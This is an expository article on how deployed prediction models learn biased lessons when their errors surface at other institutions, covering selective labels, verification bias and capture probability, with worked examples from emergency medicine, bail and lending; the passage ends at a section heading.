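# Learning from deployment when a model's errors are discovered elsewhere

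## How an error becomes a training example, or fails to

Learning from deployment means improving an AI system with data from its own use. A developer pairs the system's past decisions with their outcomes and retrains it on the pairs, so that it repeats the decisions that turned out well and avoids those that turned out badly. This works only for decisions whose outcomes are known. In medicine and in the use of AI assistants, the people who hold the training data often do not learn of an error, because it is discovered at another institution or after the user has left.

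Doctors, too, may not learn of their errors when these are discovered elsewhere. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Gordon Schiff, MD* (2018), an interview on a US government patient-safety site, Schiff, a Boston internist, described a patient with back pain whose diagnosis he might miss and who ends up at another hospital with a spinal epidural abscess, a pocket of infection pressing on the spinal cord. He said he sometimes won't hear about such a patient, or will hear only through a malpractice lawsuit, which is "not the best method for learning". In a 2008 article, summarised in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Physicians Lack Feedback on Accuracy of Diagnoses*, he had described diagnosis as a largely open-loop system, one that acts without feedback on its results.

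Spinal abscess is a good test case because it is rare, dangerous and easy to mistake for something harmless. Durant, Copos and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Delays Are Common, and Classic Presentations Are Rare*, reviewed 457 patients with the condition in a large Californian health system. In the 30 days before diagnosis, 71% had already seen a doctor about back pain, fever or another symptom that may have come from the abscess. Only about one in ten had the textbook combination of pain, fever and weakness at diagnosis. The paper also cites a study of 1.3 million patients whom emergency departments had sent home with non-specific back pain, about 0.1% of whom had a spinal abscess. A rule that sent every such patient home would be right about this disease about 999 times in 1,000, but nearly everything there is to learn about missing it would come from the one case it got wrong.

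Suppose a model takes over part of an emergency doctor's job. It reads the notes of each visit and advises sending the patient home or keeping him for tests, and the hospital retrains it every quarter on its own records. In January, it advises sending home a man with back pain. A few days later his legs go weak, and a hospital across town scans him, finds an abscess and operates. At the end of March, the first hospital's records contain the visit, the advice and the discharge but nothing after that, and the retraining software still needs an outcome for the case.

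The *outcome* of a decision is what happened as a result, whether or not anyone recorded it. The *recorded outcome* is the entry for it in the training data, which may be blank or wrong. This man's outcome is an emergency operation, but his recorded outcome is blank at best. A *label* is the answer a developer attaches to a training example, such as "safe to send home". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, and *retraining* repeats this with newer cases.

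A *reward* serves a similar purpose in reinforcement learning. The developer's software scores the answer the model produced, without supplying the right one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The hospital might give one point for every discharge without a return visit and subtract ten for every missed emergency. Software has to compute both labels and rewards from the recorded outcome because it has no access to the outcome itself. The man with the abscess never came back to the first hospital, so his case would earn the model a point.

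### Six steps from error to training data

An error in the model's advice has to pass through six steps before retraining can correct it. First, the error has a noticeable effect. Someone recognises the effect as a sign of an error, and someone records it. Someone then links that record to the index visit, the first visit, when the decision under study was made, and someone attributes the error to the model's output. Finally, the finding reaches whoever trains the model. The path is much the same outside medicine. For example, a user who copies a faulty formula from an AI assistant into a spreadsheet may notice the fault weeks later, in a different program, and have little reason to go back and report it.

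Some errors are never discovered. Many illnesses clear up on their own, as Schiff pointed out, and drugs can mask the symptoms of others, so a patient with the wrong diagnosis may get better, or seem to. In such cases, even complete records of the patient's later health would not reveal the mistake.

An error is hard to recognize even when its effect is plain. The surgeon across town who treats an abscess may have no time to ask whether an earlier doctor should have found it. Schiff gave the example of a patient with lymphoma and an enlarged spleen. It is hard to say whether he should have felt the spleen three weeks earlier, because there may be no way to know whether it was enlarged then.

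HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals' surveillance had caught harm events that reviewers from the US health department's inspector general had found among hospitalised Medicare patients. Of 266 events on which hospitals supplied information, 49% were absent from the hospitals' systems, and the reviewers could not tell for another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The same article reports that in 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. Hospitals said that 20% of the missed events were hard to distinguish from the underlying disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Some harm is unavoidable, so these figures do not measure missed errors directly. But the patients were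 in the hospital's own care, where one would expect recognition to be easiest.

Recording is a separate point of failure. Fierce Healthcare reports that 18% of the missed events were of a kind the hospital did not routinely record. Events that are recorded can also be put in the wrong category. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* finds only two reports about AI devices in the death category of the US Food and Drug Administration's database, and both describe a death unrelated to the device. A developer who trained on the category alone would wrongly treat both deaths as device failures.

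Linking a later event to the original visit is mostly a programming task when both are in one institution's records. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* (Strauss, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool at Johns Hopkins that does this. It searches electronic records for deaths in hospital, moves to a higher level of care within 24 hours and returns to the emergency department within 72 hours, then assigns each event to the clinician who had seen the patient. A clinician and an analyst checked the results against patients' charts. Before the tool, physicians had relied on their own methods. One kept a list of patients in a pocket, and another gave older patients a personal telephone number. The tool searches only the institution's own records, though, so it would ordinarily miss an operation at an unconnected hospital.

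When one institution discovers another's error, the news usually gets back only if someone chooses to pass it on. Miller, Vitous and colleagues (2020), in *Medical error professionals' perspectives on Inter-system Medical Error Discovery (IMED)*, studied cases in which one provider finds another's error and neither the patient nor the responsible provider is aware of it. They interviewed 15 medical error specialists, including ethicists, risk managers and lawyers. Eight thought feedback to the responsible provider was always obligatory, but none knew of any published guideline for such cases. Dossett, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Modified Communication and Optimal Resolution Program for Intersystem Medical Error Discovery*, also found no mechanism for reporting or investigating these errors between health systems, although hospitals have a federal toolkit for handling their own.

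Doctors who discover another doctor's error have understandable reasons to hesitate before reporting it back. In *The Challenges of Providing Feedback to Referring Physicians*, Dossett and co-authors interviewed 30 cancer specialists. Most called regular, explicit feedback ideal, but their practice varied, and they feared legal trouble and the loss of future referrals. Patients can't be relied on to pass the information back either, because they may not be told. In *Specialist Physicians' Attitudes and Practice Patterns Regarding Disclosure of Pre-referral Medical Errors* (Dossett, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2018), most specialists believed that telling patients about earlier errors did not benefit the patients. These specialists worked from referrals, so they would generally know whose error they had found, whereas an emergency surgeon may know only that the patient had been "seen somewhere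 last week".

Even with a complete link between two hospitals, it would still be necessary to work out how far the model contributed to an outcome, because a clinician read its advice and made the decision. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, note that passive reporting on AI devices, in which a regulator waits for reports instead of searching for cases, rarely separates the AI component from hardware, data transfer, workflow and the user. Attribution errors can also favour the model. They describe a study in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. The harmful advice appeared in the final documentation in 67 of those encounters, but not in the other 48. If a clinician had overruled it, the patient's later health would reflect her judgement, and a training file that paired the model's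 advice with that health would credit the model with her correction.

The finding still has to reach the people who train the model, and it can stall in the building where it arose. Schiff described a patient whose chest X-ray showed a nodule. He ordered a CT scan, the result was worrying, and the radiologist assumed that he already knew. Schiff found the result six months later, when he asked the patient about the scan in clinic. She had heard nothing and had assumed the result was fine. She later died of lung cancer, though a surgeon told Schiff that the delay had not really changed its stage. The federal reviewers also saw findings stall. Of the 48 captured harm events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to a change. A finding about a model may have even further to go if an outside company does the training.

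Moderate losses at each step add up to a large one. Suppose 100 errors have already become apparent, and each of the five remaining steps succeeds for 80% of the errors that reach it. People recognise 80 of them and record 64. They link about 51 to the index visit and attribute about 41 to the model, and about 33 reach the training team. About two thirds are lost. Perfecting one step would raise the total only to about 41, so a hospital that bought an excellent record-linking system and changed nothing else would still lose more than half of the errors.

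The 80% figure is illustrative, and it looks too high for recognition and recording. At 80% each, those two steps together would capture 64% of errors. In the federal review, hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the 266 harm events, or 35%. Counting every unclear case as captured would raise that share to about half at most.

### Four fates of a case

For the training team, a case can end in one of four ways. The outcome may be *seen*, as when the man with back pain returns to the same hospital and the missed abscess enters his file in time for retraining. Or it may be *late*. In the Californian study, patients with an earlier visit were diagnosed an average of 12.8 days after that visit, and the average leaves out delays longer than 30 days because the study looked back no further. A patient sent home in the last week of March could easily look well when the hospital retrains and be diagnosed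 by mid-April. A hospital that judged each discharge by the following 72 hours would usually close the case before the diagnosis, although it might catch a visit in between.

An outcome may also be *known to be missing*. For example, a nurse calls the patient a week later, gets no answer, and records "no follow-up". The training team cannot tell what happened to the patient, but it can count such cases, leave them out, or try to reach the patients again.

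In the remaining case, the outcome is *missing but recorded as success*. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. The developer writes a rule that a discharge went well unless the records show that the patient came back, so every missing outcome is labeled a success. Schiff's patient made the same assumption about her scan, that silence meant success.

Published models use the same rule. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models*, trained models to predict which patients would return to the emergency department of one Shanghai hospital within 72 hours. The label was 1 for the 24,117 patients who came back and 0 for the 119,075 who did not come back within a week. A patient who went to another facility the next morning would therefore be labeled 0, and the paper lists possible returns to other facilities among its limitations. The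 test data are labeled the same way, so predicting this patient's return would count as a false alarm.

Hong, Haimovich and Taylor (2019), in *Predicting 72-hour and 9-day return to the emergency department using machine learning*, narrowed the gap somewhat by counting a return to either of two emergency departments in the same city and hospital system. They could not see returns to other systems, and they say their data probably under-represent returns. Neither study's data show how many patients labelled 0, for no return, actually returned elsewhere. A return visit is also a rough proxy for an error. In Hong and colleagues' data, returning patients needed admission less often than emergency patients in general. Many returns involve no lapse in care, so some of the 1 labels are misleading too.

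False successes may be the most harmful of the four. A late outcome can still arrive, and the training team can see that a blank is missing data, although blanks cause their own problems when the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe (selective labels). A false success looks the same as a true one, and training on it pushes the model towards giving the same advice again. The damage depends on how many false successes there are and which patients they involve, and later sections examine both to test whether they are the most harmful.

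A useful number for that test is the *capture probability*, c, the chance that an error enters the training data as an error. In the example of the five steps, c is about one third if every error becomes apparent and about one sixth if only half do. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for data in which only some positive cases are labeled, also uses c for the chance that a positive case is labeled. This is the same quantity if errors are the positive cases. The methods in that survey treat an unlabeled case as one that could belong to either class, whereas a hospital that counts silence as success treats it as negative.

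A single c for a whole hospital would average over very different errors. A missed fracture that brings the patient back to the same hospital the next day has a high chance of capture. The chance is lower for Schiff's missed patients, partly because a patient angry about a wrong diagnosis has good reason to take the next complaint to a different hospital.

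## Outcomes that the decision itself hides

Some outcomes are missing from the training data because the decision prevented them. A judge who detains a defendant until trial never learns whether that defendant would have returned to court if released. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used bail to define *selective labels*, data in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. A nurse who gets no answer to a follow-up call can fill the gap by calling again, but the defendant's missing outcome can't be collected later.

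More than 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools in bail decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who builds such a tool from court records has outcomes only for the people whom judges released.

Khan, Tamer and Yao (2024), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, describe the problem using four variables. D is the decision, 1 for release and 0 for detention. Y is the outcome, 1 if the defendant returns to court and 0 if not. The data contain Y only when D = 1. The other two variables are the grounds for the decision. X is the information on file, such as the charge and earlier arrests, and U is whatever the judge noticed but nobody wrote down.

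*Man and machine* (2026), which examines AI in judicial decision-making, explains that filling each blank with the return rate of released defendants who have the same X fails when judges also act on U. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty of them have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, and 90% of these would return. Only 50% of the other fifty would. The judge sees the relatives, but no one records their presence. She releases 40 defendants from the first group and 10 from the second. Of the 50 she releases, 41 (82%) return, while 29 (58%) of the 50 she detains would have returned.

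In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) is 0.82 and P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) is 0.58. A developer who applied the released group's rate to the detained defendants would be off by 24 percentage points and could not detect the mistake from the data. Ten times as many cases from the same judge would only make the 82% estimate more precise. If the judge had decided on X alone, or by tossing a coin, the two rates would be equal and the developer could use the released group's rate for both. Researchers can partly address the problem by using differences in leniency between judges, as the contraction method does, or by putting bounds on the missing rate, but they still can't observe what a detained defendant would have done.

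Missing outcomes also hide one kind of error more than the other. A lender that judges its decisions by repayment data will see its bad loans but not the good borrowers it turned away. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. Repayment data showed whether the officer or the model was right when the officer had approved a loan the model would have refused, but not when the officer had refused a loan the model would have approved, because that loan was never made. D'Amour also points out that a bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

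### Verification bias, the older medical form

Medical statisticians worked on this problem decades before it got its current name in machine learning. To measure a test's accuracy, a hospital must compare the results with a definitive check, such as a biopsy, but doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient whose test looks normal. The resulting error in the measured accuracy is called *verification bias*. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

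Accuracy here consists of *sensitivity*, the share of ill people the test flags, and *specificity*, the share of well people it clears. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients test positive. Doctors give all 200 the definitive check and find that 100 are ill. They also check 80 of the 800 who test negative and find that 8 are ill.

| Test result | Patients | Checked | Ill among the checked | Estimated ill in the whole group |
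|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative | 800 | 80 | 8 | 80 |

Among the checked patients, the test caught 100 of the 108 who were ill, a sensitivity of 93%. But the doctors checked every positive and only one negative in ten, so about nine tenths of the ill patients the test missed were likely never checked. The correction uses the proportions among checked patients to estimate how many of the unchecked are ill. Of the 80 negatives checked, 8 were ill, or 10%, which suggests that about 80 of all 800 negatives were ill. The test therefore caught 100 of about 180 ill patients, and its sensitivity drops to 56%. Its specificity rises from 42% among checked patients (72 of the 172 who were well) to an estimated 88% among all patients (720 of 820). *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this correction and extends it to three screening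 tests.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who got the check were as likely to be ill as those who did not. That would hold if the hospital had drawn the 80 names at random. If the doctors picked those 80 because they looked unwell, the remaining 720 are probably healthier. If 5% of the 720 were ill, that would add 36 patients, bringing the total number of ill patients to 144 and the true sensitivity to 69%. The doctors' impression of who looked unwell plays the same part as the relative in the courtroom. The table is identical whether the 80 were drawn at random or picked by the doctors.

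Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure depends on very few patients. If the doctors had found 4 ill patients among the 80 instead of 8, the corrected sensitivity would be 71%, and if they had found 12, it would be 45%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, reached the conclusion in its title for tests with few known false negatives, meaning ill patients whom the test cleared. This is a problem for rare, dangerous conditions such as spinal abscess, because a hospital may find only a handful of missed cases in a year.

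The bias can be substantial. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* studied a test for breast cancer in which a laboratory examines cells drawn through a thin needle. Begg and Greenes's correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%, while specificity stayed above 99%. Multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result several times from the recorded data, gave a sensitivity of 87%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the usual kind of imputation relies on much the same assumption.

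### A model that chooses its own training cases

In these examples, people decided whose outcomes would be visible, but a deployed model's output can also determine this. For example, a model might score each loan applicant, accept everyone above a threshold and then be retrained on the accepted applicants' repayments. Slides from IBM Research (2021) describe this as the most common approach and warn that it may perform poorly because rejected applicants produce no repayment data.

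Retraining can correct only some of the model's mistakes. If the model overrates a group of applicants, it accepts them, they default, and the next round of training lowers their scores. If it underrates a group, it rejects them, so the training data never includes the repayments that would have raised their scores. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) credits Kilbertus and colleagues (2020) with showing that learning from threshold decisions can give poor results even when the population stays the same.

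Valdrighi and colleagues work in *performative prediction*, the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. For instance, loan applicants might alter their finances to suit a lender's model. Earlier work proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population does not react too strongly and the lender sees everyone's outcome. The October 2026 paper drops the second condition, and its central counterexample holds even when the population does not react.

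The counterexample, put in terms of loans, has two types of applicant, coded x = −1 and x = 1. The first type makes up 90% of applicants and the second 10%, and all applicants would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from 0 to some maximum B. It accepts an applicant if θx is at least zero, and it predicts the probability of repayment with the logistic function, σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). A larger θ therefore raises the predicted probability for the second type and lowers it for the first.

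If the lender had everyone's outcomes, training would choose θ = 0, which gives both types a 50% chance of repaying. That prediction is poor, but it is the best this crude model can do, since any larger θ would make predictions worse for the first type, 90% of applicants, and better only for the other 10%. Suppose instead that the lender starts with θ slightly above zero. It accepts only the second type, all of whom repay. Retraining on those cases alone raises θ to its maximum. If that is 5, the model now gives the second type a 99.3% chance of repaying and the first type 0.7%. The lender rejects nine applicants in ten, all of whom would have repaid, but it sees only that every loan it made was repaid.

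Valdrighi and colleagues conclude that one round of retraining on accepted cases can put the model as far from the right answer as its range of settings allows. The result shows only that this is possible, and the example makes it easier to produce by using a single number for two groups. A more flexible model could learn about the accepted group without changing its predictions for the rejected group, but it would still get no data showing that those predictions were wrong.

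Accepting a case also reveals its outcome. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, weighed the harm from a bad acceptance now against the benefit of better decisions later. In the simplest case, which ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is to start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as outcomes come in. A lender can therefore accept some bad loans in order to learn. Where the hidden outcome is a scan result, a hospital can similarly scan a few patients whom the model considers safe. If it instead scanned for spinal abscess only when a patient had pain, fever and weakness together, the model would be retrained on those patients alone. Only about one in ten patients in the Californian study had that combination at diagnosis, so the model would learn almost nothing about the rest.

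### Heart attacks and the patients nobody tested

Selective labels can leave a model without information about some patients and, worse, can reverse its ranking of who is at risk. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied this in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms of the syndrome clearly and can miss others. Doctors confirm it by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for patients they already suspect have it.

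The November 2026 study used records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. The patient had a catheterisation within ten days in 2,437 visits, and neither a catheterisation nor a stress test in another 65,854. The researchers further trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, which they used as a proxy for the diagnosis.

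The researchers evaluated the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. The untested patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers looked at who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days, which happened after 12.7% of visits. On this outcome, the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478. All three models did worse than random guessing, tending to give higher scores to the patients who stayed well.

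Doctors would catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worried them, such as the symptoms or a blood test, neither of which is in the ECG model's input. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore a sign that a doctor had another good reason for suspicion, and the model learns to treat normal ECGs as dangerous. But when the model is applied to untested patients, most of the normal ECGs belong to people who gave doctors no other reason to worry.

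The study simulates this with a form of the disease that leaves no trace on the ECG but produces another warning sign in 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Among patients without it, they test 5% of those with the safest-looking ECG and 90% of those with the worst-looking one. A patient with the safest-looking ECG therefore has an 81.5% chance of being tested if they have the hidden disease and a 13.5% chance if they don't.

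Suppose that one patient in ten has the hidden disease, whatever the ECG looks like. When the ECG looks safest, doctors test 81.5% of patients with the disease and 13.5% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease among tested patients are the original odds multiplied by 81.5/13.5, or about six, so 40% of them have it. For untested patients, the multiplier is 18.5/86.5, and only about 2% have the disease. When the ECG looks worst, doctors test 90% of patients whether or not they have the disease, so the rate stays at 10% among both tested and untested patients. A model trained on tested patients would correctly learn that, among them, the hidden disease is four times as common with the safest-looking ECG as with the worst-looking one, but among untested patients it is less than a quarter as common.

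In the full simulation, hidden cases made up 70% of all cases, and the model's AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38 when doctors relied fully on the warning sign and the ECG to decide whom to test. With the same testing, the AUC dropped below chance once hidden cases reached roughly 35% to 40% of the total. The simulation used exact probabilities instead of a trained model, so more data from tested patients would not have helped.

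A second experiment tested the explanation more precisely. The researchers trained a separate model for each form of the disease on ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had the catheter examination. They then applied these models to the untested emergency patients. The model for heart attacks caused by a fully or almost fully blocked artery, which often show on the ECG, scored 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. The rate of cardiovascular events fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth of the angina model's scores to 5.7% in the highest. A model for the whole syndrome, with unstable angina making up about 70% of its positive training cases, mixed the two signals and scored 0.517.

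The comparison between tested and untested patients has a weakness, because the outcome is a stent or bypass for tested patients but a cardiovascular event for untested ones. These events can have causes other than a missed coronary syndrome, and some very frail patients may go untested because the procedure is too risky for them. But the blocked-artery model predicted these events fairly well in the same untested patients, so they were at least partly predictable from an ECG. The reversal also appeared when the researchers counted only deaths.

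Schubert and colleagues also simulated a standard correction, which gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested. It did not prevent the reversal when the weights were based on the ECG alone, but it restored a useful ranking when they were based on the true chance of being tested, including the warning sign hidden from the model. Begg and Greenes's correction is limited in the same way. It works if the data include everything that links the choice of whom to test with the disease, but doctors' reasons for ordering a test often go unrecorded.

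### When the record shows a death

Prognosis after cardiac arrest is a hard case for the definition of selective labels, because every patient has a recorded outcome. Cardiac arrest starves the brain of oxygen, and many resuscitated patients remain in a coma. If the doctors expect no recovery, they and the family may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The record of the death is accurate, but a model meant to inform that choice has to predict whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, and a death after withdrawal does not show that.

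Under the two-symbol definition, where Y is either present or blank, this patient's outcome counts as observed. A more careful notation, which D'Amour uses for loans, solves this problem by writing Y(d) for the outcome that would follow from decision d. The record contains Y(withdraw), but the model has to predict Y(continue). In the bail case, it has to predict Y(release). Labels are therefore selective when the decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome the model has to predict, so a column can be full of selective labels even if every row has an entry.

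Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one centre. The outcome under continued treatment was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 had recovered by the study's definition. It was unknown for the other 1,429 (57%). Some of these had died of organ failure or a second arrest before doctors could assess their recovery. Those deaths did not result from a decision, so they are closer to *censoring*, which means losing track of a case before its outcome is known, but the paper groups them with the withdrawals.

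Developers could label all 1,429 as patients who would not have recovered. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors withdrew treatment in the past. If doctors then followed its advice, more patients like these would die after withdrawal, and each death would enter the next training set as an apparently correct prediction.

For each unknown case, the August 2026 study instead used three to five clinical experts' judgements of the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. A model trained only on known outcomes had an AUC of 0.882 on the known cases, but its predictions for the unknown cases differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points. A second model, trained to agree closely with the experts, had almost the same AUC, 0.884, and differed from their average by only 5 points. Comparing only how well the models ranked patients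 with known outcomes would not have revealed this difference.

Agreeing with the experts made the second model less accurate on the known cases. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. It rose from 0.116 for the first model to 0.407 for the second. Predicting the group's average recovery rate of 68% for every known patient would have scored about 0.22. The second model was far too pessimistic about patients who did recover.

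It is harder to say whether the first model was too optimistic about the unknown patients. The patients with known outcomes had unusually good prospects, because doctors tend to withdraw treatment from those they expect to do badly, and this probably inflated the model's predictions. But the experts belong to the same profession as the doctors who withdrew treatment and may share their pessimism. Shen and colleagues treat the expert judgements as beliefs, not as the truth, and no further data on these patients could show whether the model was too optimistic.

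### Outcomes that somebody saw

The case of the man sent home with back pain is different because the outcome of the decision under study, Y(discharge), did occur. The surgeon across town saw it, but it is missing from the first hospital's training data because nobody told the hospital.

The same visit also has an outcome that the discharge hid, namely what a scan that day would have shown. The second hospital's scan is good evidence, but it shows the abscess several days later. The 720 unchecked patients in the verification example fall somewhere between the defendant and this man. Their illness, if any, was already present, but nobody looked for it. Some of them will get sicker and be diagnosed later, and the hospital could still learn of those diagnoses unless it has already labelled every unchecked patient as healthy.

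No court, prison or family member has a record of what a detained defendant would have done if released. A researcher has to estimate it from other people, which requires an assumption about how those people resemble him. By contrast, the hospital that discharged the man with back pain can ask the second hospital, his insurer or the man himself what happened.

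## What a model learns when silence counts as success

The hospital that discharged the man with back pain could still find out what happened to him, but its retraining software uses only the hospital's existing records and labels every discharge without a return visit a success. One wrong label among thousands does little harm, but hospitals miss errors more often in some kinds of patient than in others. A model trained on these labels cannot distinguish a group with few errors from one whose errors mostly went unrecorded.

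Let x stand for everything the model can read about a patient. Let p(x) be the true error rate, meaning the chance that discharging a patient of type x is an error. The capture probability can also differ between patients, so it becomes c(x). A case enters the training data as an error only if the discharge was an error and the hospital captured it, so

P(recorded error | x) = p(x) × c(x).

Every other case gets the label "success", including the uncaptured errors.

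Training pushes a model towards this product. Suppose the model gives every patient of some type the same risk, m, and a share q of those patients have the label "error". Their average log loss, the usual training penalty, is −q log m − (1 − q) log(1 − m). It is lowest where q/m = (1 − q)/(1 − m), which means m = q. Here q is p(x)c(x), so the model that does best on the training data gives p(x)c(x) as the risk. More data or a larger network would only bring it closer to that number.

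The formula assumes that no successes are labeled as errors. If a share f of them were, for example because a harmless return visit counted as a failure, the model would learn pc + (1 − p)f. In the examples below, f is zero.

Suppose the hospital discharges 1,000 patients from each of two groups. Patients in group A live nearby and usually come back if they get worse. Half of the patients in group B who get worse go somewhere else.

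| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 40 | 60 |
| Recorded errors | 36 | 30 |
| True error rate, p | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Capture probability, c | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Learned risk, p × c | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The model ranks group B as safer than group A, although B's patients are 1.5 times as likely to have a missed emergency. The ranking is wrong because the hospital is 1.8 times as likely to capture an error in group A, which outweighs the difference in risk. If the hospital captured more than 60% of B's errors, the model would rank the groups correctly.

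Suppose the hospital admits every patient whose predicted risk is above 3.2%. That limit would make sense if the hospital considered one missed emergency about as bad as 30 unnecessary admissions. Both groups' true rates are above the limit, so the hospital should admit everyone. Instead, it admits group A and discharges group B. Among the next 2,000 patients, it catches 40 emergencies and misses 60. Admitting B and discharging A would have used the same number of beds and missed only 40.

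The hospital's figures would make the new rule look better than it is. Recorded errors fall from 66 to 30, a drop of 55%, while actual errors fall from 100 to 60, a drop of 40%. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the problem either, because those records are labeled the same way. The model predicts a 3.0% risk for group B, which matches the 3.0% of group B who have a recorded error.

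With 1,000 patients in each group, a difference of six recorded errors could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each group and the same rates, the difference would be 600, which almost certainly would not be due to chance, and the model would assign high confidence to the wrong ranking.

### When the ranking survives

If c is the same for everyone, the model underestimates every risk but ranks the patients correctly. With c at 0.5 in both groups, it would learn a risk of 2% for A and 3% for B. A hospital that gave its 1,000 free beds to the patients with the highest scores would correctly choose group B. A hospital that used a fixed limit of 3.2% would discharge everyone and miss all 100 emergencies, because both learned risks are below the limit.

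The order also stays the same if c rises with p, for instance because the most dangerous cases are the hardest to overlook. It reverses only when c falls by a larger factor than p rises. That could happen with patients who have no regular doctor, if they are sicker on average and go to whichever emergency department is nearest.

### The next round of retraining

Suppose the hospital follows the 3.2% rule for a quarter and then retrains on 2,000 new patients, half from each group, with the same underlying risks. In group B, the hospital again discharges all 1,000 patients, makes 60 errors and records 30, so the model still learns a risk of 3.0%.

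The hospital no longer discharges anyone in group A, so what the model learns about them depends on how the developer labels admitted patients. One option is to label them by whether doctors found an emergency during the stay. The doctors would probably find nearly all 40 emergencies, and A's learned risk would rise from 3.6% to about 4.0%. The gap between the groups would widen, and the developer could take this as confirmation that the model was right to admit A and discharge B.

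The developer could instead leave out admitted patients, because nobody saw what would have happened if they had been discharged. If the developer keeps the older records, the learned risk for group A stays at 3.6%, and again nothing changes for group B.

The developer might instead use the label "missed emergency" for everyone. No admitted patient has a missed emergency, so A's recorded rate drops to zero. If the developer trains only on the latest quarter, both groups are below the limit, and the hospital discharges everyone. The hospital then records 36 errors in A and 30 in B that quarter, so the next model admits A again. The hospital would alternate between missing 60 emergencies one quarter and 100 the next.

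Under all three labelling rules, the hospital never admits group B. These calculations also hold c fixed, although a deployed model can change it.

### Dropping the silent cases

A more cautious developer might train only on cases whose outcome someone has confirmed. Let s(x) be the chance that the hospital confirms a success, for example through a follow-up call or a routine appointment. The training data then contain a share pc of recorded errors and a share (1 − p)s of confirmed successes. The odds of an error are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the model learns

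learned odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (c / s).

These are the true odds multiplied by c/s. The results for the two groups depend heavily on s:

| Treatment of silent cases | Learned risk, A | Learned risk, B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Drop them, with s = 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Drop them, with s = 0.1 in both | 27.3% | 24.2% |

Dropping is harmless when s equals c for each type of patient, because c/s is then 1. In the second row, the hospital keeps 36 errors and 864 successes in group A, and 30 errors and 470 successes in group B, which gives exactly the true rates. This would happen if the hospital lost touch with patients for reasons unrelated to their outcomes, such as a wrong telephone number. The hospital would have fewer cases to train on, but they would be representative of their group.

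The third row is more typical of a hospital that hears mainly from patients with problems. The hospital loses nine tenths of the successes and far fewer of the errors, so both risk estimates are much too high, and B still looks safer than A. If the hospital never confirmed a success, its training data would contain only errors, and the model would learn that every discharge is a mistake.

The bias can also go the other way. If a nurse calls a week after discharge, a patient who is well may be at home to answer, while one who had emergency surgery may be in another hospital and miss the call. Then s is higher than c, and dropping the unanswered calls makes discharge look safer than it was.

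Dropping silent cases can even reverse a ranking that counting them as successes would have preserved. Suppose c is 0.5 in both groups, while the hospital confirms 20% of successes in A and 60% in B. Counting silence as success gives risks of 2% and 3%, which are too low but in the right order. Dropping the silent cases gives 9.4% and 5.1%, which are in the wrong order.

Neither method is always better. Counting silence as success keeps the order if c is constant, and dropping the silent cases keeps it if c/s is constant. The hospital can't check either condition from its training data alone, because the data doesn't show how many silent cases were errors and how many were successes.

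### Untested patients whom developers label healthy

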